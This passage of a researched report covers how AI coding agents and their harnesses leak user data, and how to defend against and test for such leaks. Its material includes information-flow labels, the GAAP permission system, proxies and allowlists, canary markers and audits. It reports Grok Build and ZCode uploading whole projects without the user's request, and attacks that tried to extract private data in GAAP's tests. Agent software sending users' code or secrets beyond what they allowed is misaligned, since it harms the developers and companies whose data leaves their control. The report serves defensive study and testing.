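Of the fifteen proposals that name an adversary, fourteen leave out the agent's provider. Under those fourteen, an agent could read a password from `.env` and send it to the provider without breaking a rule, because the provider doesn't count as an outsider. A system that treats third-party tools as untrusted might have stopped Vercel's plugin from collecting commands, but it would have allowed Grok Build's uploads to xAI.

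### Labels that travel with the data

Several of the proposals use information flow control, a technique much older than AI agents. The system labels each piece of data, carries the labels over to anything made from it, and checks them before any data leaves. In the billing project, for example, each label could list who may receive the data.

| Data | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|
| Bug report from the issue tracker | Anthropic, the issue tracker |
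| `billing.py` | Anthropic |
| Password in `.env` | the database |

Something made from two pieces of data may go only to recipients that both labels permit. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted recipients for *x*, and *z* is made from *x* and *y*, then

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

A comment that quotes only the bug report may go to the tracker. A comment that also quotes a line of `billing.py` may go to Anthropic but not to the tracker. Test output that combines a line of `billing.py` with the password cannot go to anyone, because the two labels have no recipient in common. A deny rule on `.env` would not have blocked that output, since the agent never opened the file.

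A program can leak data without copying it. For example, it could post "done" if the password begins with a letter and "finished" if it begins with a digit, and anyone who knew the rule would learn something about the password. A system designed to catch such leaks also labels whatever a program does as a result of checking labelled data.

Language models make this much harder. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used to write a given sentence, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. Once the model has read `billing.py`, everything it writes carries that file's label, even a comment that says "Fixed, thanks". This is called overtainting. Too much of it makes the system block harmless messages or constantly ask about them, and people stop using the system or stop reading the questions.

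### How GAAP handles a disclosure

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system designed for personal assistants. GAAP is the only system in the survey that treats the provider as a possible adversary. The paper's running example is an assistant that needs a user's date of birth and airline rewards number to check them in for a flight.

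GAAP has a private data store on the user's side, which holds pairs such as "date of birth" and the date itself. The model receives the names of the items but not their values. Users are supposed to keep private values out of their prompts, because GAAP treats the prompt as public. If the model needs an item that isn't in the store, GAAP gives the user the option to add it and enter its value.

The model writes a plan rather than calling tools directly. The plan is a short program in a language made for GAAP, and each instruction either calls a tool or makes a comparison that decides which instruction comes next. GAAP runs the plan and labels each value with its source, such as a named item in the store or the path of a file. A value's labels carry over to later results that depend on it, including those that depend on it only through a comparison.

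Before an instruction sends labelled data to an outside party, GAAP checks a database of the user's earlier decisions. Each entry pairs one data item with one party and records "allow" or "deny". If no entry matches, GAAP pauses and asks the user, for example, whether it may send the contents of a particular file to a particular email address. For GAAP to ask such a precise question, someone has to write a short description of each tool that identifies who receives data from it. Without those descriptions, GAAP could only ask whether to share everything in the file system with everyone the email service can reach.

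GAAP saves the user's answer and applies it to any later call that would share the same item with the same party, whichever tool the call uses. Users can also answer "just once" or withdraw a permission later. If the user says no, GAAP blocks the call and returns an error to the plan. GAAP labels the error too, because an attacker could otherwise learn something from whether a later call went through.

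GAAP also logs the data it shares, in case a recipient sends it back. After check-in, the airline's confirmation may contain the passport number that the user gave the airline. If the user then asks the assistant to email the confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as containing the passport number, because its log records that the airline had it.

The same check applies to the model's company. When the model needs to see a result before it can continue, the plan has to request that, and GAAP asks the user as it would for any other recipient. In a coding agent, this would add the missing permission prompt for sensitive reads. It would also let the agent use a secret without showing it to the model, which deny rules can't do. For example, a plan could pass the database password from the store to a database tool while the model saw only the words "database password".

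The repair benefits less, because the model has to read `billing.py`. GAAP would ask the user once whether the file may go to the model's company and remember the answer. Each saved answer records a data item and a recipient but no purpose or retention period, so it omits what contextual integrity calls the transmission principle. Permission to send the file for a repair would therefore also cover a session that the company keeps for five years and trains on.

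### What GAAP costs and what it trusts

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks, each with seven attacks that tried to extract private data. None of the attacks succeeded against GAAP, while all seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded when a second model judged each tool call, and five succeeded when a model wrote the policy from trusted information only.

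The researchers also ran two public test suites with 157 tasks in total, this time assuming the user approved every disclosure. GAAP did about as well as the unprotected agent on one suite and 10% worse on the other.

| Public test suites | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running both | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

That is about 51 cents per task instead of 18. Much of the extra cost comes from planning for situations that never arise, because the model writes several branches and GAAP follows only one.

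Some failures came from planning ahead. In one task, the plan prohibited repeating a purchase, but the shop required a one-time code and a second attempt. Debugging is largely reacting to unexpected output, so a coding agent would probably run into this problem more often than an assistant that books flights.

GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task on average, compared with 3.8 when it didn't remember answers. The test probably overstates the benefit of remembering answers, because 80 of its 100 tasks were variations on the other 20. One early task needed 57 questions without remembered answers and seven with them. Roughly half of the questions GAAP still asked were about sharing data with the model, so protecting data from the model's provider about doubles the number of interruptions.

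GAAP's guarantee depends on its own code, accurate tool descriptions and the user's answers, but it doesn't require the model, the prompt or the outside services to be trustworthy. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an attacker could still trick the agent into deleting something. It can also track only the data that passes through it. If a developer ran it beside a vendor's closed program, that program could still open the whole project and upload it, as Grok Build did.

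Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents are harder to analyse than personal assistants, because they improvise shell scripts, whereas assistants call tools with well-defined inputs. When the billing agent runs `pytest`, the command doesn't show that the tests open `.env`. A harness could ask the operating system which files a command opened and label the output with all of those files. But the tests load the password on every run, so even "12 passed" would carry the password's label, and the developer would have to answer a question each time.

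### Predicting the user's answer

Asking users fewer questions would help. Stanley and colleagues mention that a model could answer some of them instead, but GAAP would then lose its deterministic guarantee. Wu and colleagues tested how well a model can answer such questions.

The study's 205 US participants spent about 18 minutes training an imaginary assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, choosing to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

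Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. They were also less willing to share sensitive items such as Social Security numbers, and older participants chose "always" less often. The assistant's claims strongly affected sharing. When it presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data about 78% of the time. A coding agent that says it needs `.env` to fix the tests would be similarly persuasive, and its claim might be true.

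The prediction model combined each person's earlier answers with those of people who had answered similarly, and it was 85.1% accurate. Always approving would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were approvals. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the model was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9%, although always approving would have shared everything that people wanted to keep back. With the full history, the model still shared 15.2% of the items that people had refused to share.

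Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model decided only the cases it was confident about, but these were about a quarter of the total, and the user would have to answer the rest. Sensitive data was the hardest to predict because people disagreed about it most. The model was always right about fitness goals but right only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it usually refused to share things people would have shared. Wu and colleagues also tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases where people wanted to be asked again, which were probably less clear-cut.

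A more basic problem is that accuracy here means agreement with what people clicked. In the study, 97% of participants shared at least one thing a task didn't need, so a perfect predictor would reproduce those mistakes. The answers were also fairly careful, because the researchers had asked about privacy concerns at the start to put participants on their guard. A history collected at work would be worse, because it would include approvals people gave when tired, which Salerno and colleagues warn against treating as preferences.

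GAAP's memory has a milder version of this weakness. If a tired user says "yes", the answer becomes a lasting permission, but it covers one item and one recipient, and the user can find and delete the entry. In a prediction model, the same "yes" slightly changes many later decisions, and the user has no single entry to delete.

Wu and colleagues assume that the agent and the software around it are trustworthy and leave enforcement to other systems. Their model could help decide what the issue tracker may receive, but it wouldn't restrain the vendor.

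### Limits outside the vendor's program

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the vendor's program can put limits around it. The simplest limit is a network allowlist, which lets a program contact only listed addresses.

An allowlist's coverage depends on where it is enforced. According to Anthropic, the allowlist in Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands, so the agent's own web tool, hooks and local MCP servers can still connect to addresses not on it. A separate package, which Anthropic calls a beta research preview, confines the whole program, including plugins' hooks. A container (an isolated environment with its own files and network rules) can do the same with a firewall that blocks every address not on the list.

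An allowlist around the whole program would probably have stopped Vercel's plugin and ZCode, which sent its archives straight to Alibaba Cloud. It wouldn't have stopped Grok Build, which sent its uploads to the same address as its model requests. Claude Code's telemetry is now similarly hard to separate from model requests, at least in the desktop app, where both go to `api.anthropic.com`. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model.

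The list also needs a new entry for each new package source or service. An entry for a large site such as GitHub lets a command send data to any account there, because the check covers only the site's address.

A proxy that the user controls, like the one cereblab used, can decrypt each request and could reject one that is too large or contains a known password. Anthropic says such proxies work with Claude Code once the computer trusts the proxy's certificate. The user then has to protect the proxy, because it handles every prompt and file in readable form. The proxy can't read an archive that the program encrypted beforehand, as ZCode did, though it can measure its size. A search for a known password also misses altered copies.

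A gateway is a simpler kind of proxy, a server that the developer tells the agent to use in place of the vendor's address. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report that their tool counted 6,775 requests in the session logs of four coding agents over 93 days, but its gateway recorded only 91 of them. The other 6,684 came from agents logged in with a subscription, whose requests bypassed the gateway. cereblab's decrypting proxy could capture requests made under a consumer login because it intercepted all of the program's traffic.

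Session logs can also be wrong about which company received a developer's code. In one test, the gateway sent all 60 requests to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, but Claude Code's log listed the model as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

Running the model on the developer's own hardware removes the largest data flow. The developer needs suitable hardware and usually has to accept a less capable model, since the strongest ones are too large for an ordinary computer or not available to download. The harness may still send telemetry, check for updates or upload files, and connected tools still receive whatever the model writes to them. Some open-source agents can work without an internet connection, which prevents uploads, once the user also turns off updates and remote configuration.

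Telemetry could also be summarised on the machine, so that only totals leave it. Hou and colleagues' tool works similarly, although they built it to find out what existing records of agents' work leave out. It reads the agents' logs on disk and combines them with gateway records, without sending prompts to an outside collector. From 51 sessions, it could report token use, costs and the number of turns, which is close to what vendors say they want from telemetry. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small group, and the researchers haven't measured how often the tool matches records wrongly.

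Managers could also misuse local summaries by ranking staff on each developer's costs and retries, so Hou and colleagues propose voluntary collection, a minimum group size for any reported total and a ban on individual ranking. Installing a local summary tool doesn't reduce the vendor's own telemetry unless the vendor accepts the summary in place of the raw events.

### A permission for the late-fee repair

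Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about prompts, 81.3% were more willing to grant access when it had clear limits, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid watching them constantly. A permission for the billing example could read as follows.

> This permission covers 150 KB of new content, made up of `billing.py` and its tests in full and up to 50 matching lines from other source files. It covers nothing from `.env` or the Git history. The content goes to Anthropic to run the model, and any other recipient needs a separate permission. Anthropic may use it only to repair the late-fee function, not for training or product analytics. Anthropic may keep it for 30 days, or up to two years if it flags the session for misuse. The permission expires when this session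 ends.

The retention line is less tidy than most users would like, but a plain "30 days" would be false under Anthropic's terms.

The size limit has to count only new content, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request. Suppose `billing.py` is 40 KB and its tests are 20 KB. If the agent asks to read both in the third reply of a twenty-request task, the harness sends them seventeen times, or about 1 MB in all. A limit on total traffic would have to exceed 1 MB to allow the repair. The project's other files might come to 2 MB of text, but a compressed archive of the whole project might be perhaps 500 KB. If the harness uploaded that archive at the start of the session, as Grok Build did, the archive would fit under the limit and the repair would later run out of allowance. A proxy that compared each request with the previous one could count only the additions. The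 repair would then use about 60 KB plus the harness's instructions and the agent's output, so the limit could be low enough that the archive would exceed it at once.

| Channel | What could happen | Result under the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | The agent reads the two files | Allowed |
| Model requests | A failing test prints the database password | Forbidden, but file rules miss it. A proxy that knows the password could catch an exact copy |
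| Background uploads | The harness sends the whole project | Forbidden, and over the size limit |
| Telemetry | The harness reports how long each tool call took | Forbidden by the purpose line. The telemetry setting stops it, but an address list may not |
| Connected tools | The agent comments on the issue tracker | Needs a separate permission |
| Transcripts | The user agrees to share the session after a survey | Conflicts with the purpose line and the 30-day limit, so the harness shouldn't offer it |

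The size limit protects large projects better than small ones. One of the bundles cereblab captured from Grok Build was only 31,743 bytes and would have passed. The hidden marker in Claude Code's date line would also have passed, since it added almost nothing to a request that the permission allows. Only the purpose line arguably forbids the marker, and a proxy can't check a purpose.

Nothing on the developer's side can enforce the purpose or retention lines, which depend on Anthropic's systems after the data arrives, so they would have to be contract terms. Writing them into the permission would still help in a dispute, because Anthropic would have accepted specific limits for that session. Today the developer has only a general policy that Anthropic can revise.

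The developer has to write a permission like this before knowing what the task will involve, so it could fail in the same way as the advance rules in Yan's simulation, which stopped less overreach than prompts for each action. The harness could reduce the guesswork by first searching the project on the developer's machine, then proposing a list of files with their sizes. The developer would get one substantial question at the start, which fits the finding that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts.

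Some tasks will still need more access than the permission covers. If the tests can't reach the database and the agent tries to read `.env`, the harness should stop and ask a new question that names the password and the company that would receive it, without offering "Always allow" as an answer.

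## How to check that a control works

The developer can test some lines of the late-fee permission, but others depend on what Anthropic does with its copy. A developer working alone can check whether a setting keeps `.env` from leaving their laptop. Checking whether a company has deleted a file requires access to the company's systems, which outsiders rarely get without a contract, an audit or a lawsuit.

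### Markers in the billing project

cereblab's method for Grok Build works for any agent: plant canaries in a copy of the project, intercept everything the program sends, and look for the markers. Each location should get its own marker, so that a hit also identifies the route the data took.

| Marker planted in | What a hit in the traffic means |
|---|---|
| `billing.py`, which the agent has to read | The interception works |
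| A source file the repair doesn't need | The agent read too widely, or the harness uploaded the project |
| `.env`, listed in `.gitignore` | The agent opened it, a command printed it, or the harness copied the working folder |
| A file committed and later deleted | The Git history left the machine |
| A file under a deny rule | Something got past the rule |
| A file outside the project folder | The agent or harness left the project |

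The marker in `billing.py` is there to test the interception. If it doesn't appear, the interception has failed, and a clean result for the other files doesn't show that the control works.

Some markers should look like real credentials. The fake secrets cereblab used were obviously artificial, and it concedes that Grok might have had a filter for recognisable key formats that they would not have triggered.

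The tester then needs to run at least two tasks. The first can be a trivial prompt like cereblab's "Reply with exactly: OK". Anything sent beyond that prompt and the harness's standing instructions is unrequested, so the result is easy to interpret. The second should be a realistic repair, because an upload might start only when the agent edits a file or finishes a job, as one of ZCode's snapshots did.

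Next, the tester clears any leftover environment variables, then changes one setting at a time. Leftover variables misled wetlink, the developer who tested Grok's settings. cereblab changed three things at once when testing the "Improve the model" switch. The default run used a free account and 12 GB of random files, while the run with the switch off used a paid account and a small real project. This didn't matter because Grok uploaded the project both times. If Grok hadn't uploaded the project in the second run, cereblab couldn't have said whether the switch, the account or the project was responsible.

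Project size also affected how Grok uploaded data. It sent a 64 MB project to xAI's server in one piece and a 600 MB project in pieces of about 7.5 MB. At around 3 GB, it sent parts straight to Google's storage service. A company that had tested only a small project would have missed the Google address when it wrote its firewall rules.

Each run also needs a fresh project. During the 12 GB run, cereblab recorded Grok checking which files were already on the storage server. A program that checks for duplicates may send nothing on the second run because the first upload succeeded.

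Finally, the tester repeats these steps for each version and each kind of account. xAI says it never stores code from enterprise teams with zero data retention, so a clean test on a company login may not show what happens on a freelancer's. cereblab published a hash of the program file, which let wetlink confirm on another machine that both had tested the same build.

### Traffic that a tester can miss

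cereblab's early mistake about Grok's large uploads came from a macOS tool that counts network traffic, set to watch a single process. It showed less than 1 MB leaving because another process did the uploading. Watching only xAI's address would have missed some uploads as well, since they went directly to Google's addresses.

Grok emptied its upload queue, a folder on the disk, whether an upload succeeded or Grok gave up on it, so an empty queue did not show that an upload had succeeded. cereblab dropped the queue as evidence and relied on captured requests that the server had accepted.

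Even cereblab's later set-up may have missed some traffic, because it directed Grok to the proxy through an environment variable, which works only if every part of the program obeys it. In Chaser Systems' 2025 captures, some components of coding agents didn't. Chaser Systems' sandbox is the better design because it forces traffic through the proxy even from components that ignore the setting. A program can also block an intercepting proxy by accepting only its vendor's certificate, though Grok didn't do this.

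When a program encrypts data before sending it, as ZCode did, a proxy shows the tester only the destination, the time and the size, but size is more informative than it might seem. ZCode's form of encryption doesn't change the length of the data, and random data doesn't compress. If the tester adds twenty random files of 500 KB each to a folder the agent has no reason to open, and the upload grows by about 10 MB, the program is sending that folder. (A single 10 MB file wouldn't do, because ZCode skipped files over 1 MB.)

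The program also has to hold the data in readable form before encrypting it, so a tester can look for lists and temporary files on the disk. ferstar used ZCode's list of contents, and cereblab copied Grok's archives out of the queue before they disappeared. ZCode's server supplied the public key for each upload, so a tester could in principle have taken a more direct route by using a proxy to substitute their own key and then decrypting the archive, unless the program checked where the key came from.

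### Nine clean runs

The Hacker News reports that in cereblab's own comparison of coding agents, Claude Code and Codex sent no bundle of the repository. Gemini CLI sent none when idle, but it hit a usage limit before completing the realistic task.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) reports a later comparison, which ran Claude Code 2.1.270, Codex 0.147.0 and Gemini CLI 0.55.1 three times each with markers in four places. No request contained a marker or any sign of a Git bundle. The only large request outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of Codex metrics, which contained names of measurements and no file contents. AI models produce The Stochastic Parrot's articles, and this one credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as judge, a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic also makes Claude Code.

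Suppose a program uploads the project in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Nine clean runs are therefore compatible with a program that uploads the project more than a quarter of the time. The nine runs covered three products from three companies, and a clean run of Codex is no evidence about Gemini CLI, so each product has only three runs and its bound is higher, at 63%. Getting the bound below 1% for all three products would take 897 clean runs.

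That many runs of a one-line prompt could be automated, but they wouldn't be independent. The Stochastic Parrot used one prompt on one machine with default settings. If a server-side flag decides whether an account uploads, the second and third runs mostly repeat the first. If the outcome is entirely fixed for each account, any number of runs counts as one observation and the bound is 95%. If a vendor had turned uploads on for one account in twenty, a tester with a single account would miss it 95% of the time, however many runs they did. Catching it with 95% probability would take 59 accounts, chosen at random.

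The bound also assumes that the test detects every upload. If it catches only half, the largest *p* compatible with the results doubles. A text search for a marker fails on a compressed archive, which is why cereblab had to clone the captured bundle to read the file inside. Searching for Git bundles covers that case, and checking large requests covers large archives in other formats. The test could still miss a small archive in another format.

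cereblab's comparison is stronger evidence despite having no published run count here, since it came from somebody whose methods had already caught a real upload. A tester without such a record can write a short script that packs the project and sends it, then check that the test raises an alarm.

This arithmetic is unnecessary if the marker turns up even once. One captured bundle containing the marker proved that Grok Build 0.2.93 uploaded files it had not read, and testing a second project mainly ruled out that the first was a special case.

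### Passing the test on Monday

On 13 July, after xAI changed its server's settings, cereblab ran Grok Build six times and saw no uploads. By the formula above, six clean runs still allow an upload rate as high as 39%. The result was convincing because cereblab had also captured the server's new instruction not to upload, and an observed cause is much stronger evidence than a few clean runs.

A vendor could use the same mechanism to turn on an upload the day after a test, or only for some accounts, without changing the program's version number. As of mid-July, according to The Hacker News, xAI had not said whether its switch covered every account or was permanent. A program can also behave differently depending on how the tester connects. Claude Code's hidden date marker ran only for people who had changed the address that receives their requests, so a tester with an ordinary login and a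 transparent proxy would not have triggered it.

The simplest precaution is to save the server's settings reply with every run, so that later readers know which instructions the program was following. wetlink went further by testing `disable_codebase_upload` with uploads forced on. wetlink's published script reports failure if it observes nothing or if Grok's log lists the server as the source of the result, because neither case shows that the user's own setting works. Grok updates automatically, so wetlink tells users to run the script again after each update.

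A policy change can also make a test result out of date. Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, even though several of its enterprise customers had zero data retention agreements. A capture on a customer's machine would not have shown this change.

### Code, builds and auditors

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
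| Traffic capture | What one program sent from one account at one time, and to whom | Content encrypted beforehand, uploads the test didn't trigger, and anything after arrival |
| Reverse engineering | Features in the installed program, including dormant ones | Whether the server turns them on, and code the analyst didn't find or understand |
| Published source | The same features, in a form many people can read | Whether the vendor built the installed program from that source |
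| Reproducible build | That the installed program matches the source | What the server tells the program to do, and what the company does with the data |
| Outside audit | Servers, access records and internal practice | Anything outside the agreed scope or before the auditors arrived |

Traffic captures are good for identifying who receives data. cereblab's capture showed Grok sending usage events to Mixpanel, an analytics company, as well as to xAI. Reverse engineering is better for finding code that could run later, such as the dormant upload code in Grok Build 0.2.99. The program also contained the name of the Google storage bucket in readable text.

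xAI and Z.ai both published source code after the incidents. xAI's release runs to 844,530 lines, according to Willison, who used Claude Code to help search it. It arrived as a single commit, so readers can't see how the upload developed. The Stochastic Parrot later searched the released code and found no mention of Git bundles or of `disable_codebase_upload`. If the current program comes from that code, the upload of whole projects is gone, and so is the setting that used to block it. A line in a user's configuration file that was a real control in July may now do nothing, which would matter if xAI ever restored the feature under another name.

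A reproducible build can confirm that the installed program comes from that code. An outsider compiles the published source and checks that the result is identical, byte for byte, to the file the vendor distributes. Without this check, readers of the source are trusting the vendor to have published the code it ships. The matching hashes that cereblab and wetlink obtained are a weaker check, since they show that two people had the same program but not which code it was built from.

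Z.ai released ZCode's source on 21 September. *Z.ai apologised, open-sourced ZCode, and wiped the commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that ferstar confirmed the upload code was gone but found only two commits. The missing history could have shown when engineers added the snapshots, what they thought the snapshots were for, and whether the Repo Wiki explanation is correct. Huxiu's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), which republishes an article from the technology site InfoQ, argues that a useful audit needs the code from the time of the uploads as well as the repaired version, along with the design of the server's interfaces and an account of what happened to the data from arrival to deletion.

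Z.ai may have left the history out for an innocent reason. Old commits can contain passwords, as the billing project's do, and companies often publish a clean copy to avoid exposing them. Old releases also remain on users' machines. By 20 September, ferstar had compared version 3.12.3 with 3.14.0 and found that the upload component no longer loaded, the code that requested credentials and encrypted the snapshots was gone, and the server's address for issuing credentials returned a "not found" error.

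### An empty bucket

Z.ai also commissioned two assessments of its storage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry, found no data in the Alibaba Cloud bucket that had received the snapshots. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, reported that the bucket and everything in it had been deleted. Z.ai says it never used the code for training and has promised to publish a full report.

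TechNode noted on 24 September that the full reports had not been disclosed, nor had whether anyone had opened the snapshots. There is no sign that Z.ai has published the reports since, so the public knows the findings mainly through Z.ai, which paid for them.

If accurate, they show that one bucket was empty when somebody looked. They don't test Z.ai's original claim that it destroyed each upload as soon as it had generated the wiki page. If that claim were true, the bucket should have been nearly empty before any clean-up. An auditor could have checked this on 18 September, but after the deletion nobody can, unless Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud kept records of what had been stored and who had read it. At least one snapshot did arrive, a public project of 538 files that ferstar's copy of ZCode had compressed to about 15 KB.

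xAI's deletion has even less behind it. cereblab noted on 14 July that nobody had confirmed it was complete. The next day, xAI's statement, as Willison quotes it, referred to "all retained data deleted" and also said "we are deleting" the data, so it is unclear whether the work was finished even on the company's own account. Axios listed how customers could verify the deletion among its open questions, and no independent confirmation appears to have followed.

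An outsider can't confirm by testing that a company has deleted data. Anyone can request a file from a server and get an error, but the company decides what the server returns. The data may also survive in a backup, an engineer's working copy, a search index built from it, or a model trained on it. To prove deletion, somebody would have to examine every place a copy could be, and only the company knows the full list.

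Outsiders can sometimes prove that a deletion control failed. A developer can plant a file containing a fake cloud key that alerts its owner when anyone tries to use it. If an alert arrives months after the promised deletion, a copy leaked or survived. If no alert arrives, the developer learns very little, because a company can keep a file for years without trying the keys in it.

ZCode's encryption could have made deletion easier to audit. Reading any archive, including backup copies, required Z.ai's private key, so destroying the key would have made them all unreadable. If Z.ai had kept the key in a hardware device that can't export it and that logs each use, an auditor could also have counted how many archives anyone had opened. The auditor would still have had to rely on Z.ai's account of any copies the company had already decrypted. Z.ai hasn't said how it stored the key.

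### A letter with a deadline

On 20 September, Huxiu reported that a customer, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, had written to Zhipu. The customer said its own forensic work had found automatic bulk uploads that might include source code, version history, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information. It asked Zhipu to account for deletion, where the data had gone and the logs, and to reply in writing by 10 October. It reserved the right to claim damages, complain to regulators and sue.

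Two of its points are specific enough to check. Some of ZCode's requests went to a Singapore entity although the service agreement was with a company in Beijing, which raises the question of whether code left China. The customer also detected an upload in the early hours of 18 September. Z.ai could still have fixed the problem before its apology at 17:44 that afternoon, as it claimed, but the fix would have come very late.

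Chengming was founded in April 2026, so it may have little to lose and little leverage. Zhipu had not responded publicly when Huxiu's article appeared, and no reply or lawsuit seems to have become public since. A company can refuse a written request for logs unless a court or regulator compels it to produce them.

### Consent and defaults in EU law

European data protection law would give a regulator better tools than cereblab or ferstar had. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative act. Under its recitals, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. A user who never found a training switch has therefore not consented under the GDPR.

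A company may not need consent, though, because the regulation allows other legal grounds. A vendor could claim a "legitimate interest" in debugging or abuse monitoring, provided the person's own interests don't override it. The rule on defaults applies whichever ground the vendor chooses. Unless the user changes a setting, the vendor may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects and how long it keeps the data. This is close to Apthorpe's test of necessity. Git history contains colleagues' names and email addresses, so a vendor would have trouble justifying why it uploaded that history automatically to answer a prompt that asks for "OK".

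The GDPR covers only personal data, so it wouldn't protect the late-fee formula, but the older ePrivacy Directive may. It requires consent before anyone accesses information stored on a user's device, except for access strictly necessary to provide a service the user explicitly requested. In its 2019 Planet49 judgment, which concerned a pre-ticked cookie box, the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule applies whether or not the information is personal. Reading `billing.py` to repair it easily fits the exception. Bundling 199 files and their history probably doesn't, though a vendor would argue that background indexing is part of the service. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending both laws.

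The GDPR also puts the burden of proof on companies, which must be able to show that they follow its principles, including limits on storage, and that they got consent where they rely on it. Regulators can demand documents, inspect premises and equipment, order erasure, ban further processing, and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover. An inspection could test a deletion claim in a way no outside researcher can, if it happens before the evidence is gone.

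### A switch that left collection running

*Rodriguez v. Google* is the closest American precedent for a privacy switch that controls something different from what users think. According to the class action's official website, *Rodriguez v. Google LLC Class Action Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs had turned off a Google account setting called Web & App Activity, but Google still received data about what they did in other companies' apps because those apps contained Google's code. The class covers people in this position between July 2016 and September 2024.

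In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay over $425 million, which Fortune (2025) puts at about $4 for each of some 98 million phones. The jury sided with the plaintiffs on two privacy claims, both of which required it to find that users reasonably expected privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). Google said the decision misunderstood how its products work and that its privacy tools give people control over their data.

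Google then argued that each user's case was different, but Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026) quotes him as saying that the plaintiffs' central theory, that collecting data after promising not to is offensive in itself, was "perfectly susceptible to collective proof". MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026) reports that in August he refused to set the verdict aside and denied the plaintiffs a new trial.

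Google also argued that the data wasn't tied to anyone's identity, a defence that coding-agent vendors use too. It cited an appeals ruling that had cleared Microsoft over similar analytics. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict*, the judge answered that Google had promised users not to collect this data, so the court couldn't judge its contents apart from that promise, and that the Microsoft case involved no claim of deception. By that reasoning, calling a log of shell commands "anonymous" would be a weak defence for a vendor that had promised not to collect them.

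By the same reasoning, Grok Build is a harder case. xAI's "Improve the model" switch described a use of data, and as far as anyone knows, turning it off did stop that use. A plaintiff would have to argue that a reasonable user also took it as a promise about collection. If the Google verdict stands, a vendor's safest response may be to promise less, by labeling its switches so narrowly that nobody can say they failed.

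The remedy was also limited. Seeborg denied the plaintiffs a permanent injunction and Google's profits from the data, according to Courthouse News' *Judge denies disgorgement, decertification efforts in Google privacy suit*, so the verdict doesn't order Google to change how the switch works. Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September 2026. It has yet to argue the appeal before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). Before Google filed the notice, the class website said that no money would be available until the appeals were over.

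Many developers would not have qualified, because the court excluded people who had only an employer-managed Google account from the two privacy claims that succeeded. Much of the code that agents read belongs to employers, and a company whose repository went to a vendor's storage would more likely have to sue over its contract or trade secrets. To do so, it would need evidence of what had left its machines, such as a captured bundle containing a marker.
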